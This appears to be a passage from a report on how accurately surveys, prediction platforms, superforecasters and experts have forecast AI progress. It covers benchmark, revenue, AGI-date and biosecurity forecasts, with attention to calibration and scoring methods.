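Respondents had reason to think $16bn was low. The survey's background notes gave OpenAI's projection of $11.6bn in total revenue for 2025, and pointed out that its annualised revenue by December would have to be higher. That left little of the $16bn for Anthropic and xAI.

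Forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question and started with much the same view. In March 2025 the median on *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) was $17.5bn, from nine forecasters. By August the estimate had risen to $29.9bn, very close to the result, but much of the growth had already happened by then.

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to quadruple, but it rose by about 50%. Those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention. Epoch AI suspected that most of the others had just picked a round number.

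### Intervals and timelines

A little over a third of the respondents to each question also gave an 80% interval. An average of 81% of these intervals contained the result on the five benchmarks, almost exactly what good calibration requires, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark figure is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of intervals would normally provide, because all the intervals for a question were tested against the same outcome. When a result landed near the middle of the crowd's forecasts, most intervals were bound to contain it.

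People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on average (0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

People with later dates for human-level AI forecast the benchmarks as well as those with earlier dates, which limits what the survey can show about the longer term. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away if they doubt that the tests measure what matters. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next survey, remarked that a naive reading would put the world on course for human-level AI in 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date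 was 2030.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also reported its own staff's results. Three of them placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They beat the crowd on Cybench and public concern, and did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted higher scores than AI achieved.

### One forecaster's second attempt

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who has since joined METR, came third in the 2025 survey. Cotra had registered forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and reviewed them a year later on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, while the revenue forecast of about $17bn was far too low. Cotra noticed that forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

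On 14 January 2026 Cotra made a new set of forecasts for the end of that year.

| Measure | End of 2025 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (November) |
| FrontierMath, original problems | 40.7% | about 80% | 94% (September) |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5bn | $110bn | about $175bn for the whole industry (June) |

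The time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth had recently looked faster. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) calls the January forecast much too conservative. In it, Cotra guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

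Based on the newest figures, Cotra seems to have revised her forecast too far upward. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours comes from new and harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the starting value of 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling that value every 3.6 months for a year would give about 49 hours. Cotra's January forecast was therefore either about right or about half the correct figure, and her revised guess of more than 100 hours was at least double either figure.

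In January, Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about 20%. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August AI had clearly managed two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, a simple story game. Of the less likely five, AI had not organised a wedding, but Cotra thought it had met one task "in spirit" by proving new theorems of publishable quality, though it perhaps couldn't write them up well enough for a journal.

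The stated probabilities were holding up well in August. They implied about four successes among the likelier tasks and one among the others by the end of December, and roughly three and one had occurred so far. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, which may also be true.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project accepted answers to the second survey until 25 January 2026. The survey again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added "uplift" (how much AI speeds up work such as programming). The organisers do not appear to have published the median forecasts, so outsiders cannot yet compare the crowd's forecasts in the two surveys. The questions run to 31 December 2026, and all those with known rules were still open in early December.

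Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has copies of some of the questions, which give a rough idea of what people expected. One is *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* The answer will come from a line fitted to the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months, which reduces the effect of any single unusual measurement. In March 2026 the traders' median was about 3.9 months, close to METR's 3.6 in November. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours had implied a doubling about every 5.2 months. But unlike Cotra, the traders had seen Claude Opus 4.6, and the models released by March already gave a doubling time of 3.7 months.

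A second copied question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The best score was 154 in December 2025. Cotra expected 169 a year later, in line with the recent trend of 15.5 points a year, and traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected about 172. FrontierMath scores rose faster than Cotra had expected. By June, traders on Manifold (2025) were about 99% sure that the best score would reach 80% in 2026, both on the original problems and on a harder tier where the record had been 18.8% in December.

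Forecasts of uplift will be hard to score because estimates of the actual uplift vary widely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was doubling the speed of coding. The evidence he considered ranged from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times.

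After the revenue error, Cotra raised the forecast from $17bn for 2025 to $110bn for 2026, but nearly all of that increase came from the higher starting point of $30.5bn. The new forecast implied 3.6-fold growth, slightly less than the 3.8-fold growth Cotra had predicted for 2025. Cotra described it as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with what had just happened, but five times $30.5bn would be about $150bn. The forecast did have a wide range, from $60bn at the 20th percentile to $300bn at the 80th.

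The companies themselves expected revenue growth to slow. Epoch AI cited reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most, which would put the total between $67bn and $122bn. But early in the year Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold annually, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175bn a year by June. If OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for only half of that, they needed just 26% more growth in the second half of the year to reach Cotra's forecast of $110bn. So Cotra's forecast may well have been too low again, though part of any excess could be due to accounting. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its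 own share.

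## The record of prediction platforms on AI questions

Prediction platforms have resolved thousands of questions about AI, compared with about ten at a time for a yearly survey, and they keep every forecast with its date. They ought to be the best place to look for improvement, but the people who audit these records have nearly always pooled questions from different years. The only published comparison between two rounds dates from 2023.

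### How the platforms combine and score forecasts

Metaculus users state a probability or a distribution and stake no money. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus has also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result away from 50% to correct for biases that forecasters share.

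When Metaculus scores the crowd over a question's whole life, it weights each forecast by how long it stood. Suppose the crowd says 40% for one month and 70% for the next two, and the event then happens. The Brier score is 0.36 for the first month and 0.09 for each of the other two, for an average of 0.18. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.09, so the choice of method alone can produce very different scores for the same crowd.

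Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. Manifold works similarly but uses a virtual currency called mana. Confident traders can bet more and move the price further, whereas the Metaculus median gives no more weight to a very confident user than to one who is guessing.

Real money may not make prediction markets much more accurate. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, found that Hypermind's play-money markets had an average Brier score of 0.119. The real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi scored 0.155 and 0.151, after an adjustment for their different mixes of topics. Hypermind published the comparison itself, and the platforms had few questions in common, so the result supports rough equality at most.

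Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices were too close to 50% when the outcome was far off. For Kalshi contracts with more than a month to run, the average correction would turn a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 75%. Many AI questions run for much longer than a month, but Le did not measure them separately.

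### The audit of 2021

In July 2021 an independent forecaster reviewed 259 AI questions on Metaculus, 64 of which had resolved in a form that allowed grading. The reviewer used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid giving credit for forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, a count that low would occur about 2.5% of the time. The true probability is higher because progress in AI affects many questions at once. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what perfect calibration would have given. But a Brier score can easily hide this sort of bias, because an event that fails to happen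 improves the score whenever the crowd gave it less than a 50% chance.

On 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than expected eight times and slower eight times. The forecasters had no consistent bias here, but they were far too confident. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have. In one case a cryptocurrency boom had driven up the price of graphics chips.

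Seven questions that asked when something would happen had also resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. This is weak evidence that the crowd underestimated progress, because such questions resolve only once the event has happened, so early events are counted first. The auditor therefore checked how many of all 41 date questions, including the open ones, the crowd had expected to resolve by then. The crowd had given eleven of them at least a 25% chance. The forecasts implied that about six or more of those eleven would have resolved, and four had.

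If anything, Metaculus users slightly overestimated AI progress in the summer of 2021, just before Hypermind's forecasters began to badly underestimate progress on MATH. The two findings are compatible, since most of the Metaculus questions covered only a few months and many were not about benchmarks. But early forecasters did not all err in the same direction.

The audit also had a gap because many AI questions were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote them told the auditor that up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened.

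### Was Metaculus near chance?

In March 2023 another outside analyst compared Metaculus' record across topics and found that the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those in the artificial intelligence category, barely better than answering 50% every time.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
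| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

As expected, the community's scores are worse for forecasts made further ahead, and at a year they are no better than a coin flip. But the Metaculus Prediction seems to do better further ahead, which makes no sense as a general rule. The rows cover different questions, because only a question that stayed open for a year can have a forecast from a year before. With 13 questions, a single 90% forecast that turns out wrong instead of right raises the average score by 0.06, more than the difference between the community's scores at one month and at one year.

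This audit also contains a rough test for improvement. Across 1,374 questions on all topics, newer questions had slightly better (lower) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.14 between publication date and score. Across the 33 AI questions, newer questions had worse scores, but the correlation of +0.18 could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.32). Newer questions also had to resolve quickly to be in the sample. There was no sign that Metaculus users were getting better at forecasting AI, though 33 questions could have revealed only a very large improvement.

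Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, arguing that the analyst had used only a small part of its AI questions. It added three related categories, which gave it 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numbers or dates for answers.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
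| Uninformed forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The community prediction improved on an uninformed forecast by 17% for yes-or-no questions and by 44% for the rest. The uninformed forecast was 50% for yes-or-no questions and a flat distribution over the allowed range for the others. Making the community's forecasts more extreme improved them on yes-or-no questions but worsened them on the others. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that making an overconfident forecast more extreme makes it less accurate. This agrees with what the auditor found in 2021.

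The main dispute was over the 0.207. Metaculus pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will do worse than that on any question whose true chance lies between 30% and 70%. Its staff then ran a simulation:

1. Take the crowd's average probability on each of the 64 questions and assume that it is the true chance.
2. Draw a random yes or no for each question using those chances.
3. Calculate the crowd's Brier score on the invented outcomes.
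4. Repeat many times.

In nearly a quarter of the runs, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 even though its forecasts were perfectly calibrated by construction. The real score was therefore ordinary for a well-calibrated crowd facing hard questions, and Metaculus concluded that "near chance" was the wrong description.

The simulation rebuts the criticism that the crowd was badly calibrated, but a calibrated crowd can still know very little. In the narrower set of AI questions that the March analyst used, a little over 36% had resolved yes. Someone who gave that probability to every question would have been calibrated and scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. If the wider set had a similar share of yes answers, the community's 0.207 on that set is about 11% better than this baseline. Nobody knew the share in advance, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd, but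 it suggests that the crowd had a modest amount of information about AI in these years, and rather less than it had on other topics.

The first step also has a technical problem. A commenter on *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* explained why a probability averaged over time should not be expected to match how often events happen. If the forecast for a coin flip is 50% before the flip and 100% after it lands heads, the average is 75%, yet every coin with that average landed heads. An ideal forecaster of such coins scores 0.125 over the two periods. The Metaculus simulation would treat 75% as the true chance and give the same forecaster an expected score of about 0.19 or worse. Its simulated scores are therefore probably too high, which makes the real 0.207 look more normal than it was. The simulation also assumes that the questions are independent, which has the opposite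 effect, because related questions would make scores vary more by luck.

Neither side set out to measure whether forecasters improved. Their averages mix questions from several years, and the AI categories include questions about laws, company strategy, funding and hardware as well as what AI systems can do.

### Two tournaments compared

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts that became the AI Progress Tournament on Metaculus, which had prize money and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used those 69 questions to look for bias.

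Prieto noted the percentile at which each result fell in the Metaculus Prediction when the question closed, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Over all the questions, the results were spread about evenly across the percentiles, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers published. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

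AI systems may have improved faster than people expected while the rest of the world reacted more slowly. In the 2025 survey, respondents overestimated public concern, which fits this reading, but underestimated revenue by almost half, which does not. Prieto gave other reasons for caution. Some of the computing questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes have no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Only the benchmark questions are clearly about AI progress, and their results suggest that forecasters underestimated it, as in the first year of Steinhardt's contest.

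The forecasts were not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which a flat distribution over the allowed range scores 0 and higher is better. The tournament's average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical and date questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than the flat distribution. The biggest errors were not cases of a record falling on the last day. When forecasters overestimated, they tended to do so by a lot, with more results below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasts scored no worse on questions with about two years to run than on those with less than one. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25.

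In an appendix, Prieto compared these results with an earlier tournament from late 2019 and early 2020. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a platform's AI forecasts from one round to the next.

| | Earlier tournament | AI Progress Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 34 (23 yes-or-no, 11 numerical) | 69 |
| Forecasters | Top Metaculus users and AI safety experts | Metaculus users competing for prizes |
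| Average log score, numerical questions | 1.77 | 0.70 |
| Overall bias | None found | None found |
| Bias on benchmarks | Too few questions to tell | Underestimation |

The later round did much worse, but the earlier average comes from 11 questions and a more select group of people. The score also depends on how the questions were written, because it compares the crowd's forecast with a flat distribution over the allowed range. Doubling that range makes the flat distribution half as tall, so if nobody's beliefs change, the score rises by 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. Ranges two to three times as wide in the earlier tournament would be enough to produce the whole gap. The comparison therefore can't show that forecasters got worse, though it gives no support to the idea that they improved.

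Most of the questions Prieto graded also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about whether people learned from those releases.

### Questions resolved since 2024

No platform or outside analyst appears to have published yearly accuracy figures for AI questions from 2024 to 2026. The large recent studies either leave AI out as a category or pool the years. Le's data run to the end of 2025, but the categories are sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into "Other", which also includes celebrity events and makes up 42.5% of all markets. Servan-Schreiber combines science, technology and health, and reports Brier scores of 0.103 for Polymarket and 0.192 for Kalshi. These scores come from only about 28 and 37 markets respectively, and there is no way to tell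 how many were about AI.

Manifold has the best data. The blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* groups Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets by topic and scores their probabilities from three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. Its skill scores compare the markets with a forecaster who gives every market in a topic the same probability, equal to the share of that topic's markets that resolved yes.

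| Topic | Markets | Early | Halfway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

About 32% of the AI markets resolved yes, so the skill scores correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08. Traders started with less information about AI than about American politics, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end. This fits Metaculus' suspicion that AI questions are harder than most. According to the post, a newly opened market with a year to run contained almost no information beyond the average for such markets, whatever its topic. That is discouraging for AI, where people most want forecasts a year or more ahead.

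A reader pointed out a flaw in these figures, and the post's author accepted it. The analysis excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, but nobody can know either fact three days after a market opens. The author tried to fix this, found it surprisingly difficult, and said the post would return to draft. The scores may be roughly right, but they are not broken down by year, so even a corrected version would not show a trend.

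Some of the tools for a better analysis exist. The pseudonymous developer wasabipesto built the website Calibration City, which lets users filter markets by keyword and plot accuracy against date. In 2024 a donor, Ryan Kidd, urged the developer to add a page tracking forecasts about AI capabilities and AI companies. The developer agreed that AI should be a main topic, but was reluctant to publish overall Brier scores for platforms, because the platforms' questions differ so much that comparing the scores would be misleading. The successor site, Brier.fyi, compares platforms only on matched questions, and had 931 of them when it opened. It ranked Metaculus best on scientific topics.

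The same objection applies to comparing one platform with itself in different years, since the mix of AI questions on Manifold surely changed between 2023 and 2026. To test for improvement, an analyst would need to group questions by the year they opened. Grouping them by the year they resolved would repeat the problem of the 2021 audit, since fast progress makes some questions resolve early. The analyst would also need to take forecasts from a fixed time after opening or before the scheduled deadline, and include overdue questions in the sample. Each question would need a reference forecast and a label for which answer meant faster progress.

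An analyst would also need about 200 independent questions in each year to have a good chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 in the average score from one year to the next. So many are needed because scores vary widely between questions. A calibrated forecaster who says 30% every time, for example, scores 0.09 when the event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does, a standard deviation of about 0.18. Metaculus had 64 questions in its whole history up to 2023. Manifold's 4,215 would be more than enough if they were independent, but many markets on the same model release or benchmark will resolve together.

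### The dates for general AI

The best-known AI forecasts on Metaculus have no accuracy score. They answer two long-running questions about when someone will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can do a wide range of human tasks. The easier question is about "weakly general" AI, which must, among other things, solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a car from instructions and pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

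| When the forecast stood | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The earlier dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and the latest from Metaculus. The jump between 2022 and 2023, which people often cite as proof that forecasters learned from the success of language models, may come partly from new people with different opinions. Forecasters certainly changed their minds, but the crowd on the easier question also grew from about 20 in 2020 to 747 in 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026.

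Even before the outcome is known, one can test whether forecasts moved by a reasonable amount. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in a probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. For example, a single move from 50% to 100% gives 0.25 for both. The March 2023 analyst applied this test to Metaculus' AI questions over the second half of each question's life. The squared changes added up to 0.022, while uncertainty fell by 0.014. This would suggest that the crowd moved too much, but the difference was not statistically significant.

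One of the AGI forecasts can now be partly graded. In 2023 the crowd gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026. The question was still open when that month ended, so the result will fall in the later half of the 2023 distribution. This would happen to a calibrated crowd half the time, so it is only slight evidence that the crowd overestimated the pace of progress. The delay may also be due more to the question's rules than to the technology, because a single system has to perform all the tasks and someone has to demonstrate it. The 2021 auditor had noticed that records sometimes stood only because nobody had tried to beat them.

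If the question on weakly general AI resolves near the current median of September 2027, accuracy will have improved greatly, since the 2020 forecast will have been more than 22 years too late, the 2022 forecast 15 years too late and the 2023 forecast less than two years too early. But the crowd was still uncertain in 2026. The middle half of its distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder version. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that both questions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

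## The 2022 expert and superforecaster tournament, scored in 2025

The crowds on prediction platforms change from year to year, so a better forecast may only mean that better forecasters have joined. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) reduced this problem by asking the same people the same questions several times. In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity. The tournament covered 59 topics, including AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Many topics had separate questions for different dates, making 172 questions in total.

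Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the next stage, the institute merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of debate, until 31 October. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so on the longest-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

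### What changed between the first and final stages

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, so they gave only a 5% chance to a score more than about five points above the existing record. Minerva had set that record, 50.3%, at about the time these forecasts were due, and many superforecasters had evidently missed it. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps just because more of them had heard about Minerva's result.

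By October the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts substantially. At least one team had read about the first year of Steinhardt's contest and cited its forecasters' underestimate of progress on MATH as a warning not to repeat the mistake. But the superforecasters could have made much of this revision, like Hypermind's that summer, from Minerva's result alone.

In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, which had most of another year's evidence, doubted that the superforecasters' forecasts were high enough. It gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The superforecasters did slightly better than this suggested. The institute calculated that they had given the MATH outcome a probability of 9.3%, which appears to mean the chance of a score at least that high. If so, the result fell at about the 91st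 percentile of their forecast, inside their 90% interval.

So the revision was a real improvement, since GPT-4 easily passed the first-stage 95th percentile in 2023, but it stopped short.

Forecasters seem to have changed their views more in response to news than to debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants also estimated the date of "advanced AI", a single system that meets four set tests. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38% over the tournament, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could account for the rise.

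Debate probably did harm on at least one AI question, which asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. Experts started with much higher figures than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting spending. The final medians for 2024 were $65 million for experts and $35 million for superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure was already wrong when the institute published its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, since GPT-4 probably cost around $60 million.

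Participants who commented on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* partly blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished were therefore a smaller and probably keener group than those who started, so even the XPT doesn't quite compare the same people at the start and the end.

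### The AI forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about tests of AI systems, including QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
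| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If these are the chances of at least as much progress as occurred, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that on all but one question, where the experts came close. With four independent questions, a calibrated group would average as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time, and as low as the experts about 4% of the time. The questions weren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme. Luck might explain the experts' bias, but it is still unlikely to explain the superforecasters'.

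The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. The experts gave it nearly four times the superforecasters' probability, but their Brier score was only slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.95, and both were close to the worst possible score of 1. A logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, so the experts' advantage would be as large as that of someone who said 94% over someone who said 25%. How much better the experts did on this question therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule.

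The expert figures also come from few people. On some of the XPT's AI questions, only five AI experts answered. In Hadshar's data, the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In a survey shortly afterwards, the median was 5%. Five AI experts had answered in the tournament and 23 answered the survey, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

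### Equal accuracy overall

Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steinhardt's ranking of AI experts above superforecasters is therefore correct for the AI benchmarks, but not in general.

The climate questions help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

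In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't. But specialists may also just expect more from their own fields, and in 2022 high expectations happened to be right for AI. One superforecaster recalled that many others had suspected AI was being overhyped again, as it had been for decades. Similar skepticism about hydrogen would have made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate.

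Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median forecast on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, which on a bell curve is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. A median cancels errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error that most people share, so it helped little on the Olympiad or carbon capture questions.

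Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, and it doesn't show who is right about human-level AI. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%.

### Why two simple rules did so well

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of the Forecasting Research Institute's simple baselines, no change and trend extrapolation. There is weak evidence that the group medians beat the no-change baseline, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

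The institute attributes this seemingly damning result largely to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as those involving nuclear weapons or bioweapons, and others were about slow-changing quantities that kept to their trends.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. A rule of always forecasting 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0100. A perfect forecaster, who says 1%, expects 0.0099, and a cautious one, who says 5%, expects 0.0115. The perfect forecaster therefore does only 0.0001 better than the rule, while the cautious one does 0.0015 worse. In the 99% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the rule gets a perfect score of 0. Scores on a set with many such questions therefore show little about forecasting skill.

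The success of the two rules across the whole tournament is not good evidence that they would have beaten people at forecasting AI. The no-change rule would have given a MATH score of 50.3%, a worse forecast than the median of either Metaculus or the XPT's AI experts. Extending Steinhardt's 2022 estimate of the monthly gains in a straight line would have taken the score past 100% before the end of 2023. A trend rule for benchmarks therefore has to allow for the ceiling, and its accuracy depends on how it does so.

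### A later round on AI and biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Like the XPT, the study included both specialists and superforecasters. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then said how their estimates would change if AI systems acquired each of 13 capabilities, and when they expected AI systems to acquire each one.

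The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent did not expect an AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

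Forecasters therefore underestimated AI again, more than two years after the XPT and long after the release of GPT-4. Most of them predicted that a capability was at least five years away when it was about to arrive. The miss is a little less telling than it looks, partly because the experts specialized in biology, not AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also explains that the researchers measured the virologists' performance only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents may have overestimated the human teams as well as underestimating AI. In addition, capabilities that arrive early can be checked first, as in the 2021 audit of Metaculus, and the other 11 may still arrive on time or late.

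Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted what AI would help people do. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless type of virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known.

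| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit from AI. But the small numbers don't explain why the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of a result this low would have been less than 1%.

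Superforecasters came closest in both conditions, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Greater scepticism about AI does not explain their accuracy, since their medians imply that language models would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third. The virologists missed by so much mainly because they thought novices would do well even without AI.

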